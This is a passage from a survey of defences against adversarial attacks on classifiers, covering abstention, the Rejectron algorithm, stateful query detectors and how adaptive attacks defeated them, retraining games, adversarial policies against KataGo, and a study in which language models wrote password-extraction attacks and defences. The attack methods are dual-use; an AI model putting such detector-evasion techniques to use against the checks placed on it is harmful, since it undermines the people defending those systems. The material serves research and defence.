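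The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, gives each model's accuracy at 80 per cent coverage:

| Model | Clean images | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet (September 2018) | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended, trained on extra bird and bicycle pictures (October 2018) | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
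| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li (January 2019) | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A confidence threshold alone did little to protect the undefended models. Both could decline a fifth of the images, and both still got more than 90 per cent of their answers wrong under SPSA and the boundary attack.

The December 2019 entry got everything right, but the attacks were fixed and not designed to beat that particular model, so this result is much weaker than the contest's goal. Brown and colleagues had warned that such a test would be easy to pass for the wrong reasons, and wrote a defence of a few lines to prove it. It adds random noise to the image and rounds the model's output to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary, so the boundary attack can't locate it reliably, and the rounding masks the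 gradient that SPSA tries to estimate. The defence does nothing against rotations and shifts, because that attack tries them all.

Qin and Uesato's entry was a more serious defence, combining adversarial training with a penalty for sharp curvature in the loss near the training images. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin et al., 2019) reports that this method achieved 47 per cent robust accuracy on ImageNet against a strong white-box attack with an *ε* of 4/255. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because ImageNet has a thousand classes and the ImageNet model could not decline. But a method that failed on more than half of ImageNet images under small perturbations had probably not solved the problem of arbitrary ones.

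A perfect score on 100 images is also limited evidence. A model that failed on 3 per cent of such images would still get all 100 right about one time in twenty.

The open contest appears never to have taken place. In the last status note on the project page, the organisers said they were verifying the December entry and "preparing to launch" the full version. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the page in an index of open-source software, dates that note to April 2020. The same index lists the questions and code changes people submitted, under *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*, and none of their titles mentions a launch. One person asked whether the organisers had abandoned the contest, and another later asked about its status. Others asked which of the supplied images counted as unambiguous and whether some training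 labels were wrong, so people had questions even about images of birds and bicycles. According to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, the code was last changed on 17 September 2020.

### Training a model to lose confidence

Ordinary adversarial training does not train a model on images more than *ε* away from the training images, so the model may misclassify such images with high confidence. In 2020 David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains the model to lower its confidence as an image moves away from the training data.

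During training, an attack looks for the perturbation *δ* within *ε* that gives some wrong label the highest probability. The engineer then trains the model on the altered image, but with a softened target:

target = *λ* · (all probability on the correct label) + (1 − *λ*) · (equal probability on every label)

where *λ* = (1 − |*δ*|/*ε*)^*ρ*, and |*δ*| is the largest change to any pixel. With *ρ* = 10, the value they used, the target softens quickly. Suppose there are ten labels. An unaltered image has a target of 100 per cent for the correct label. If the attack uses a tenth of its allowance, *λ* is about 0.35 and the target falls to about 41 per cent. At half the allowance, *λ* is about 0.001, so the model learns to give each of the ten labels about 10 per cent.

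The hope is that the model's low confidence will extend to perturbations larger than *ε*. To give an unfamiliar image low confidence, the model only has to treat it as unfamiliar, whereas labelling it correctly requires recognising what it shows. After training, Stutz and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which the model still gave an answer for 99 per cent of the clean images it classified correctly.

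The model was trained only against changes limited per pixel, then attacked with larger changes, changes measured in other ways, and altered borders around the picture. It resisted these new attacks better than a model given ordinary adversarial training, and it was more accurate on clean images. The attacks were adaptive, searching for the wrong answer with the highest confidence and using up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. But on CIFAR-10 most kinds of attack still fooled the model more than half the time. It also did somewhat worse than ordinary adversarial training against the perturbations that both had trained on.

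Later methods changed how the model decides when to decline. In 2022 Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained a second output to estimate whether the first was right, and combined the two. In 2023 Jiefeng Chen and colleagues objected that researchers usually let models decline altered images without penalty. A model can then score well by declining images with changes so slight that it should have classified them. They penalised the model for declining, more heavily for smaller changes, and had it decline when a search close to the image found a different label. By this measure, their method reduced the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3 per cent compared with earlier methods.

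All of these methods rely on attackers being unable to make the classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. A section below covers attacks on confidence scores.

### One confident mistake is enough

Goodfellow objects to relying on abstention because a fixed model will still answer some inputs wrongly, and the test set attack needs only one such input.

For the invented classifier above, the 0.99 threshold cuts *r*, which now means the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers wrongly, from 0.02 to 0.001. This lengthens the average search from 50 tries to 1,000, but over 10,000 inputs it lowers the attacked error rate only from 99.5 per cent to about 90 per cent. Over 100,000 inputs, the rate would be about 99 per cent even with the threshold. The threshold also reduces the model's coverage by a fifth.

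Declining at random doesn't solve this either. Suppose a model gives the wrong label for a particular input half the time and declines the other half. An attacker who keeps sending that input will succeed on half the attempts until the model changes.

Abstention helps much more against an attacker who has few attempts and no private copy of the model. An attacker who can try only 100 ordinary inputs has about an 87 per cent chance of finding a mistake when *r* is 0.02, but less than a 10 per cent chance when *r* is 0.001.

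Goldwasser and colleagues made the same objection and tested it on handwritten letters. They trained SelectiveNet, which they describe as the state of the art in selective classification at the time, on eight lower-case letters. On new letters of the same kind, it declined to classify 21 per cent and got 0.02 per cent wrong. When half of the test letters were capitals, which it had not been trained on, it declined 46 per cent, mostly capitals, and its error rate was only 0.8 per cent.

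Goldwasser and colleagues then simulated a spammer. For each letter, the attacker found one ordinary image that a classifier misread and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 steps out of 256. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet declined only 24 per cent of the set and had a reported error rate of 77 per cent. That rate looks too high for a set that was half ordinary letters, so the exact number is doubtful, but they state that SelectiveNet got all the adversarial images wrong. They expect the same result from any selective classifier that decides what to decline before it has seen the attack.

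### Choosing what to decline after the attack

Their remedy is to let the defender see the attacker's inputs, without the correct labels, before choosing *S*. The resulting guarantee covers any inputs, including ones chosen by an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of *h*, the training data and the algorithm.

An example with one number as input shows why the unlabelled inputs are necessary. Suppose the correct label is "positive" between two unknown points on a line and "negative" elsewhere. If the training examples are positive at 4, 5 and 6 and negative at 2 and 9, the positive interval starts between 2 and 4 and ends between 6 and 9. A classifier that declines in those two gaps makes no mistakes. But if every training example is negative, the positive interval could lie in any gap between two of them, and a classifier that declined in every gap would answer almost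 nothing.

The defender can use the test inputs to narrow down where it declines. For example, it can decline only in gaps that contain more than ten test inputs and answer "negative" everywhere else. The positive stretch fits inside one gap, so the defender makes at most ten mistakes.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to more complicated classifiers:

1. Train *h* on *n* labelled examples. The attacker then studies *h* and supplies *n* test inputs, some or all of them adversarial.
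2. Look for a rival classifier of the same type that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share *ε* of the test inputs, decline every input on which they disagree, and repeat step 2 with the inputs that remain. Otherwise, stop.

(Here *ε* is a share of the inputs, not the size of a perturbation.)

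Few mistakes remain when the algorithm stops. The correct rule agrees with *h* on all the training examples, so it is one of the possible rivals. If *h* were still wrong on more than a share *ε* of the test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on that many, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never declines a training example, since every rival agrees with *h* on those. Honest inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so the algorithm is unlikely to decline many of them.

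With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of test inputs that the model answers wrongly and the share of honest inputs that it declines are both at most

*ε*\* = √((2*d*/*n*) · log₂ 2*n*) + (1/*n*) · log₂(1/*δ*)

Here *δ* is the permitted chance of failure and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number of points that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2, because no interval can include two points and leave out a third between them.

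With *d* = 2, 10,000 examples and a 1 per cent chance of failure, both shares are at most 7.6 per cent. With a million examples, the limit falls to 0.9 per cent. The defender can also lower one limit by raising the other. With 10,000 examples, lowering the limit on mistakes to 2 per cent raises the limit on declined honest inputs to about 29 per cent. These are worst-case limits, and actual results may be much better.

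A better algorithm could not improve the guarantee much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some problems, the number of labelled examples and the number of test inputs must both grow in proportion to *d*/*ε*². Halving both shares therefore takes about four times as much data.

The guarantee holds even against an attacker with no restrictions, but it has limits. In the first example, it permits up to 763 mistakes in 10,000 inputs. That is low enough to stop a spammer from flooding a service with copies of one picture, but an intruder needs only one mistake to get in. The method also requires the defender to wait for a batch of inputs, so it doesn't suit a phone lock, which has to decide immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running it daily on a site's uploaded images and removing offensive ones later.

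The formula gives no useful limit for large neural networks. If a network had a VC dimension of a million, the limit would fall below 100 per cent only with more than 50 million labelled examples. The proof also assumes that some classifier of the chosen type is always right. If the best one is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that mistakes and declined honest inputs will both stay below 5 per cent.

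### The cost of computing it

Rejectron needs at most 1/*ε* rounds, and each round takes one training run. To find a rival, the defender builds an artificial training set that combines the real training examples, labelled by *h*, with the remaining test inputs, given the opposite of *h*'s labels. The set contains each training example *n* + 1 times so that training won't favour a rival that disagrees with *h* on any of them in order to disagree on more test inputs. For 10,000 examples that is about 100 million entries, although a program could give each example a large weight instead of copying it.

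The harder requirement is that every run must find the classifier with the fewest possible errors on this set, even if no classifier fits its labels perfectly. Nobody knows how to do that efficiently, even for many simple types of classifier. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replace this requirement with a learner that only has to cope with errors in one direction. They also prove that this one-sided problem is equivalent to learning a classifier that can decline, so a defender can't make do with anything weaker. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) describes its algorithms as the first complete ones whose running time stays manageable as the number of input features grows. They work for some basic types of classifier, such as those that split the inputs with a single flat boundary.

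In their experiment with letters, Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler version. They trained one model to read letters and another to tell training images from test images, then declined whatever the second model marked as clearly belonging to the test set. With a suitable threshold, this method made few mistakes and declined few legitimate letters, both for the repeated images and for the capitals. But the simulated spammer made no attempt to vary its thousands of nearly identical images, which made them easy to spot.

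*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the method from single labels to sequences of actions. A system trained to imitate an expert stops acting when other models that fit the same demonstrations would act differently.

### Declining one input at a time

Many classifiers must respond to each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel et al., 2023) studies this case. In each round, an attacker either inserts any input or lets an honest one through, and the model isn't told which. The model answers or declines, then learns the correct label. A wrong answer always counts against it, but declining counts against it only if the input was honest. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) uses the same scoring.

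The model can do very well if the distribution of honest inputs is known. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, describe a method that keeps track of every rule consistent with the labels so far. It splits these rules by the label they give each new input, positive or negative, and scores each group by how much uncertainty it would leave. If both scores are high, the method declines to label the input. Otherwise, it gives the label with the higher score.

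A mistake means that the correct rule is in the group with the lower score, so every mistake cuts the remaining uncertainty by at least a quarter. The score starts below (1 + *β*)^*d* and can't fall below 1, which limits the number of mistakes to

*d* · log(1 + *β*) / log(4/3)

The defender chooses *β*. A larger value allows more mistakes but makes the model decline fewer honest inputs, at most 2*T*/*β* on average over *T* rounds. With *d* = 2 and *β* = *T* = 10,000, the attacker can cause at most 64 mistakes, and the model declines at most two honest inputs on average. If *T* and *β* are both raised to a million, the limit on mistakes rises only to 96.

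The test set attack fails here because the model changes. Once it learns the correct label for an input, it discards every rule that misclassifies that input, so it can't get the same input wrong again.

The results are weaker if the model doesn't know the distribution of honest inputs. Blanchard and colleagues show that if the attacker has to fix all the insertions in advance, the model can keep mistakes to the order of *T*^*α* and declined honest inputs to the order of *dT*^(1−*α*), for an *α* that the defender chooses. They also prove that no method can do substantially better on every problem. With *α* = ½, *d* = 1 and 10,000 rounds, both are about 100, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 1,000 for the previous best method.

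An attacker who adapts to the model's answers is harder to handle. For linear classifiers with *p* input features, the limits then include a term that grows with *p*⁵. With only ten features, *p*⁵ is 100,000, so the limits give no protection over 10,000 rounds.

All of this depends on the model receiving correct labels. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that either guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early, or declines to guess and waits. Running the program soon reveals the right answer. A spam filter or a face-recognition gate usually gets no such correction unless a person provides it. If attackers choose their insertions in advance, the model can do without labels for the inputs it declines and keep nearly the same guarantee, but it still needs feedback when an answer it gave was wrong.

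## The case for changing the model and limiting access

The test set attack fails against Blanchard and colleagues' sequential method because the model corrects a mistake once it learns the right label. In 2019 Goodfellow called a fixed model a "sitting duck" and argued that every successful defence would have to keep changing in some similar way.

He was fairly confident that a changing model was necessary but doubted that it would be enough. He suspected that leaving out any other necessary part, such as abstention or limits on access, could make the rest of the defense look useless in a test.

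### Random answers

A deterministic model repeats its mistake every time. A fixed rule for abstaining makes the first mistake harder to find but doesn't stop an attacker from repeating it. An operator could have the model choose its answers at random, with fixed probabilities for each input. Suppose the model answers "cat" for one photograph of a dog with probability 0.45, "dog" with probability 0.35 and something else with probability 0.2. An attacker who keeps sending that photograph gets a wrong answer 65 per cent of the time.

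A random model misclassifies an input more than half the time whenever the correct label isn't its most likely output, because some other label is more probable and the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. An attacker who finds one such input can keep submitting it, so over a long enough attack the model can't hold its error rate below 50 per cent unless it has no such inputs.

Randomness slows the attacker down. A single wrong answer may have been luck, so the attacker has to send each promising input several times to estimate how often it works, then decide whether to settle for it or look for a better one. Randomness helps more against targeted attacks than untargeted ones. With ten classes, the attacker's chosen label can be the most likely output and still appear only slightly more than 10 per cent of the time.

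### A model that remembers its inputs

Goodfellow's simplest example of a changing model memorises every input it receives and declines any it has seen before. Against the classifier with an error rate *r* of 0.02, an attacker who may send 10,000 inputs finds a mistake after about 50 tries. The attacker then sends 9,950 copies of that input, but the model declines them all, so the attacker causes one mistake instead of 9,951.

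The attacker would cause more mistakes by sending only new photographs, about 200 mistakes, or 2 per cent. Any mixture of new photographs and copies causes fewer, so on average the attacked error rate can't exceed *r*. No fixed model with a comparable *r* can keep its attacked error rate this low over a long attack. However, the changing model may decline nearly everything the attacker sends, which is acceptable for a spam filter that treats declined messages as spam.

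Goodfellow offered this as a toy defence, and it is easy to break. It recognises only exact copies, so an attacker can change the picture slightly and the model will probably get it wrong again. The defender could decline near matches too, but the attacker could then make larger changes. Goodfellow foresaw this arms race but did not try to work out who would win.

An attacker with a private copy of the model doesn't need to send the same photograph twice. The attacker could screen about 500,000 ordinary photographs, collect 10,000 that the model misclassifies, and send each one once, for an error rate of 100 per cent. Goodfellow hoped that a better defence would change so unpredictably that a stolen copy would soon be out of date.

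The defence also declines legitimate duplicates. If a newsletter goes to a thousand subscribers and the filter checks each copy, the filter passes the first and declines the other 999. This problem is easy to miss on standard test sets because they rarely contain the same image twice.

### Detecting similar queries

Attackers who estimate gradients or follow a decision boundary have to send many nearly identical images, which most honest users don't do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner used this difference in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) to build a detector that examines a user's whole query history instead of one input at a time.

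The detector converts each image into a list of 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar images similar lists. When a new image arrives, the detector finds the 50 closest images among the same user's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order.

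They measured how often the detector would catch an attacker before one adversarial image succeeded. Each detection costs the attacker an account.

| Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returns only labels | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient estimation | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation, queries disguised by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
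| Boundary attack, queries disguised by a neural network | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Attack through a substitute model built around one image | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison and starts again after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51. That allows about 289 detections in 14,720 queries, so the detector caught the ordinary boundary attack at almost every opportunity. Disguising the queries helped the attacker, but the attack was still expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that staying undetected on one account would cost an attacker about $1,500 for a single adversarial image, compared with $20 without the defence. They assumed a service that stores the last 10,000 queries and charges $1.50 per thousand queries.

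The detector does not protect against attacks prepared on another model, so Chen and colleagues combined it with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other models. This cut the success rate of one-step transfer attacks from 73.8 to 14.4 per cent, but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent.

They also acknowledge that an attacker who would accept any mistake needs only about 13 ordinary images to find one, because their undefended classifier got 8 per cent of images wrong. The detector would not flag so few images. It would stop the attacker from sending thousands of copies from one account, but the attacker could send dozens more from each new account.

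New accounts are often cheap, and *Blacklight* (2020) points out that a persistent attacker with many of them can complete an attack despite Chen and colleagues' detector, which resets after each detection and catches only a small share of the attack's queries. Blacklight compares each query with earlier ones from all users. It reduces an image to 50 short codes, called hashes, computed from overlapping runs of pixels, and rejects the image if about half of them match those of an earlier image. This resembles Goodfellow's memorisation defence, extended to near matches. *MalProtect* (2023), a detector for attacks on malware classifiers, also pools the queries of all users.

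No existing attack succeeded against Blacklight in its designers' tests. The operator has to clear the shared memory about once a day, but the designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to succeed with even the fastest attack.

### How attackers defeated the detectors

When a detector rejects a query for being too similar to an earlier one, the sender learns of that similarity. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six existing attacks to use this information. They tested the attacks on Blacklight and two other such detectors. Against each detector, at least one attack succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on every dataset they tried.

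The defence also added little to the attacker's costs. On CIFAR-10, a gradient-estimation attack that normally takes about 900 queries took about 1,540 against Blacklight and cost less than a dollar more. The largest increase in any of the tests was about $18. Against Chen and colleagues' detector, Feng and colleagues mostly didn't need the adapted attacks, because ordinary ones succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time using 2 to 21 accounts. Some of these attacks were newer and needed far fewer queries than the ones Chen and colleagues had tested, and some had an easier goal or had access to the model's scores.

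Stricter detection did not stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold, every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time, and Blacklight wrongly rejected 0.9 per cent of about a million ordinary images, up from 0.2 per cent. When Blacklight was combined with a second detector, the best attack still succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Giving random answers to suspicious queries would hide the rejections, but a user who sent the same unaltered picture twice might get a wrong label.

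The adapted attacks were less effective on text. The Blacklight defence cut the success rate of a word-substitution attack on film reviews from 100 per cent to zero. A preliminary adaptation of the attack raised the rate back to 78 per cent, but it had to change a fifth of the words on average, which a reader might notice.

Later work has looked for better signs of an attack than similarity between two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the success of adaptive attacks to comparing each new query with earlier ones individually. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that stills from a security camera can look like an attack because they are so similar. It also describes a detector that ignores similarity and flags accounts that send many images for which the model's top two labels are almost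 equally likely. Attackers' queries tend to be close to the boundary between two labels, while most ordinary photographs are farther away.

### Query limits and hidden scores

Goodfellow's case for limiting queries depends on the model also changing. Changing a model too fast would probably make it less accurate, so a query limit is meant to keep attackers from finding new mistakes faster than updates remove old ones. With an *r* of 0.02 and a limit of ten queries a day, an attacker with one account needs about five days to find a mistake, so a daily update might make many unfinished searches useless.

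Commercial limits can be far looser. In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, 50 queries take less than two seconds, and even the 10,000 needed on average for an *r* of 0.0001 take less than six minutes. Strict limits also depend on checks that stop an attacker from opening many accounts. With a limit of ten queries a day per account, Feng and colleagues' 1,540-query attack would take five months from one account but could be finished in a day from 154.

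An operator can also return only the label and withhold the scores. Feng and colleagues attacked Blacklight both with and without scores, though their aim was not to measure how much withholding them helps. The table gives their most successful targeted attack of each kind and the average number of queries its successful attempts used.

| Images | With scores | With labels only |
| --- | --- | --- |
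| CIFAR-10 | 99% (1,540 queries) | 98% (1,294 queries) |
| Celebrity faces, 307 people | 100% (7,719 queries) | 93% (8,931 queries) |
| ImageNet | 100% (10,551 queries) | 50% (27,620 queries) |

Withholding scores appears to help most on ImageNet, which has by far the most classes, but the comparison is rough because attacks that used scores and attacks that used only labels measured the size of a change differently. The benefit also depends on the attacker's goal and the detector. An untargeted attack that used only labels succeeded on 93 per cent of ImageNet images with about 1,000 queries, and a targeted one succeeded on 96 per cent against another detector, PIHA.

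Limits and detectors can also make a model harder to copy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that some copying methods send highly similar queries too, so the same kind of detector can catch them.

### Retraining as a repeated game

Operators have always retrained spam filters when spammers found a way through. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues tried to anticipate these workarounds in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), which treats filtering as a game. The spammer loses something with each change to a message and gains something when the message gets through. The filter computes which changes would be worth making, then becomes more likely to flag messages that look like the result.

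Suppose, for example, that 100 honest messages and 10 spam messages contain a certain mixture of words. An ordinary filter estimates that 9 per cent of messages with this mixture are spam and lets them through. But if spammers could easily rewrite 200 blocked messages to have the same mixture, the filter should estimate that 210 of the 310 messages, or 68 per cent, are spam and block them all.

In experiments on spam, Dalvi and colleagues' filter did much better than one trained in the usual way. Their model requires knowing what each change costs the spammer and what a delivered message is worth to them. It also assumes that the spammer is trying to evade the ordinary filter. A spammer who learns about the new filter can try to evade it too, and the filter may then have to change again.

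*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) describes four rounds of such a game with internet traffic classifiers. These classifiers can't read encrypted data, so they identify an application from the size, direction and timing of the first 30 packets of a connection. Censors can use them to block particular applications. An evader padded and delayed packets to make blocked traffic look like traffic from a chosen permitted application. After each round, the censor trained a new classifier on the disguised traffic, and the evader trained a new disguise against that classifier.

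| Retraining rounds completed | Disguises that worked | Improvement for the censor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82.4% | |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 points |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 points |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 points |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 points |

Each round of retraining helped the censor a little over half as much as the one before. If that continued, the evader's success rate would level off at just under 40 per cent, though four rounds are too few to be sure. Retraining worked much better against two older evasion methods, whose success rates fell from about 60 per cent to about 17 per cent.

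These figures are an upper bound on what an evader could do in practice, because the method had access to all 30 packets before altering the first. When it had to alter each packet as it arrived, its average success rate on the same traffic was 33.2 per cent, even against classifiers that had not been retrained. The censor was also at a disadvantage, because it trained only on disguises from the latest round.

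Giving the classifier more packets worked better than retraining it. When the censor waited for 50 packets instead of 30, the evader's success rate fell from 82.4 to 43.6 per cent, and with 100 packets it fell to 26.1 per cent. The classifier stayed about as accurate on ordinary traffic. But the evader altered only the first 30 packets in these tests, so the benefit might shrink once evaders learned to alter more.

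In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), language models wrote programs to extract a secret password and programs to protect it. Within ten rounds, the models had written defences that stopped every attacker tested. The defences also had to keep answering harmless questions, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. However, the attackers came from earlier runs and did not adapt to the new defences. The result therefore shows that known attacks can be easy to patch, but not that new ones would fail.

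### KataGo

The longest public record of this kind of contest comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The opponent exploits KataGo's tendency to misjudge the safety of its own stones when they form a closed loop, and captures the whole group before KataGo protects it.

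KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such loops. Newer versions defended well against the original opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested whether retrained opponents could still win.

They also ran nine rounds of their own, training KataGo against the latest opponent and then the opponent against the new KataGo. They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was the problem. The results depend on how many positions KataGo's search examines before each move, which its developers count in "visits". Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

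| Program | Opponent | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, before the fix | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without loops | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
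| KataGo after nine rounds | Last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Opponent trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Nearly all the successful attacks used some kind of loop. The differences between them are subtle to a human player, and none is much harder to defend against than the others. KataGo learned to beat each version it trained against, usually in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits, but did not learn the general rule that a beginner can pick up from a short explanation.

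In the new attack without loops, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and the latest loop attack to KataGo's training, but another retrained loop attack beat the May 2024 version in more than half of games.

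Retraining made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained opponent in the table almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more deeply, whereas the original attack had quickly learned to beat the original KataGo at that depth. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make attacks impractical to find. So far, finding them has remained practical, and the last opponent in the series needed only about a quarter of the computation used to train the KataGo it faced, including KataGo's original training.

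These experiments test retraining without limiting access. Each opponent trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, as often as it needed. An operator who limited the number of games and updated the program while an opponent was still learning would be harder to beat, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying such defences. Operators can't impose these limits on Go programs that people can download, such as KataGo.

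## Can a model tell when it is being fooled?

Letting a model decline protects a system only if attackers can't easily find inputs that get a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Confidence far from the training data

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that mean nothing to people but get a confident label from a network, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a collection of images in each generation and keeps a new version if it gets a higher confidence for some label than any earlier image did. Against a network trained on MNIST digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, an image of static that the network labelled as that digit with 99.99 per cent confidence.

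A larger network, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 labels was about 22 per cent, although 45 labels had an image that it classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. Regular patterns were far more effective, reaching a median of 88 per cent in 5,000 generations. Some contained a fragment of the object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

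Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, while photographs occupy a tiny part of it. An image can therefore lie deep inside the region the classifier labels "baseball", where confidence is high, and still be far from any photograph of a baseball.

They also tried two remedies. The first added a "fooling image" label and retrained the network on the images that had fooled it. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this made no difference. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn with the same kind of program, so it had partly learned to recognise a drawing style, which an attacker can change. The second remedy averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs. An evolutionary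 algorithm still found images with at least 90 per cent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 labels.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this kind of overconfidence is built into networks made of linear pieces, which include most common networks. Suppose we multiply all the values of almost any input by a growing number *α*. Because the network has finitely many pieces, the input eventually stays in one of them. Inside that piece, each label's logit changes at a constant rate as *α* grows. Unless two rates are exactly equal, the gap between one label's logit and all the others grows without limit, and that label's probability approaches 100 per cent. If there are two labels and the gap between their logits is 0.5*α*, the confidence is 62 per cent at *α* = 1, 99.3 per cent at *α* = 10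 and 99.995 per cent at *α* = 20.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because no pixel can be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9 per cent confident, then clipped the pixels to the valid range. On all four datasets they tried, the network was still more than 95 per cent confident for at least 98.7 per cent of the clipped images.

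Some older classifiers don't have this flaw. Radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples, spread their confidence almost evenly over the labels when the input is far from every example. Hein and colleagues found a training method that helps deep networks, though they had no comparable guarantee for them. The method takes noise images, searches close to each one for the image that makes the network most confident, and trains the network to be unsure about that image. The table shows the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network with and without this training.

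| Input | Ordinary training | Trained to be unsure about noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 11.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs altered by an attack | 100% | 63.3% |

The training did not reduce accuracy, and it almost eliminated confident answers to noise. It did not change the average confidence for CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like the training images. Average confidence fell for attacked photographs, but the chance that an ordinary photograph got a higher confidence than an attacked one was only 51 per cent, so a threshold could hardly separate them. The method therefore helps least against an attacker who starts from a real photograph.

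### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should correctly label 90 per cent of the inputs to which it gives 90 per cent confidence. Neural networks are often overconfident even on ordinary inputs. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number *T* before converting the logits to probabilities. If two labels have logits of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98 per cent, and setting *T* = 2 lowers it to 88 per cent. The engineer picks the *T* that best matches confidence to accuracy on held-back examples.

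A calibrated model still makes confident mistakes. If it gives 99 per cent confidence to its labels for 5,000 test photographs, about 50 of those labels will be wrong. The confidence score is still useful to an honest user who sends a random photograph, but an attacker needs only one of the 50, and calibration does not limit how easy it is to find.

Altered images are a separate problem, because they don't come from the same source as the data the engineer used to choose *T*. Temperature scaling never changes which label gets the highest score. With two labels, it also doesn't change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so any threshold applied after scaling has an exact equivalent before scaling. In the example of the growing *α*, dividing the logits by *T* only means the attacker has to go *T* times as far.

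### Ten detectors

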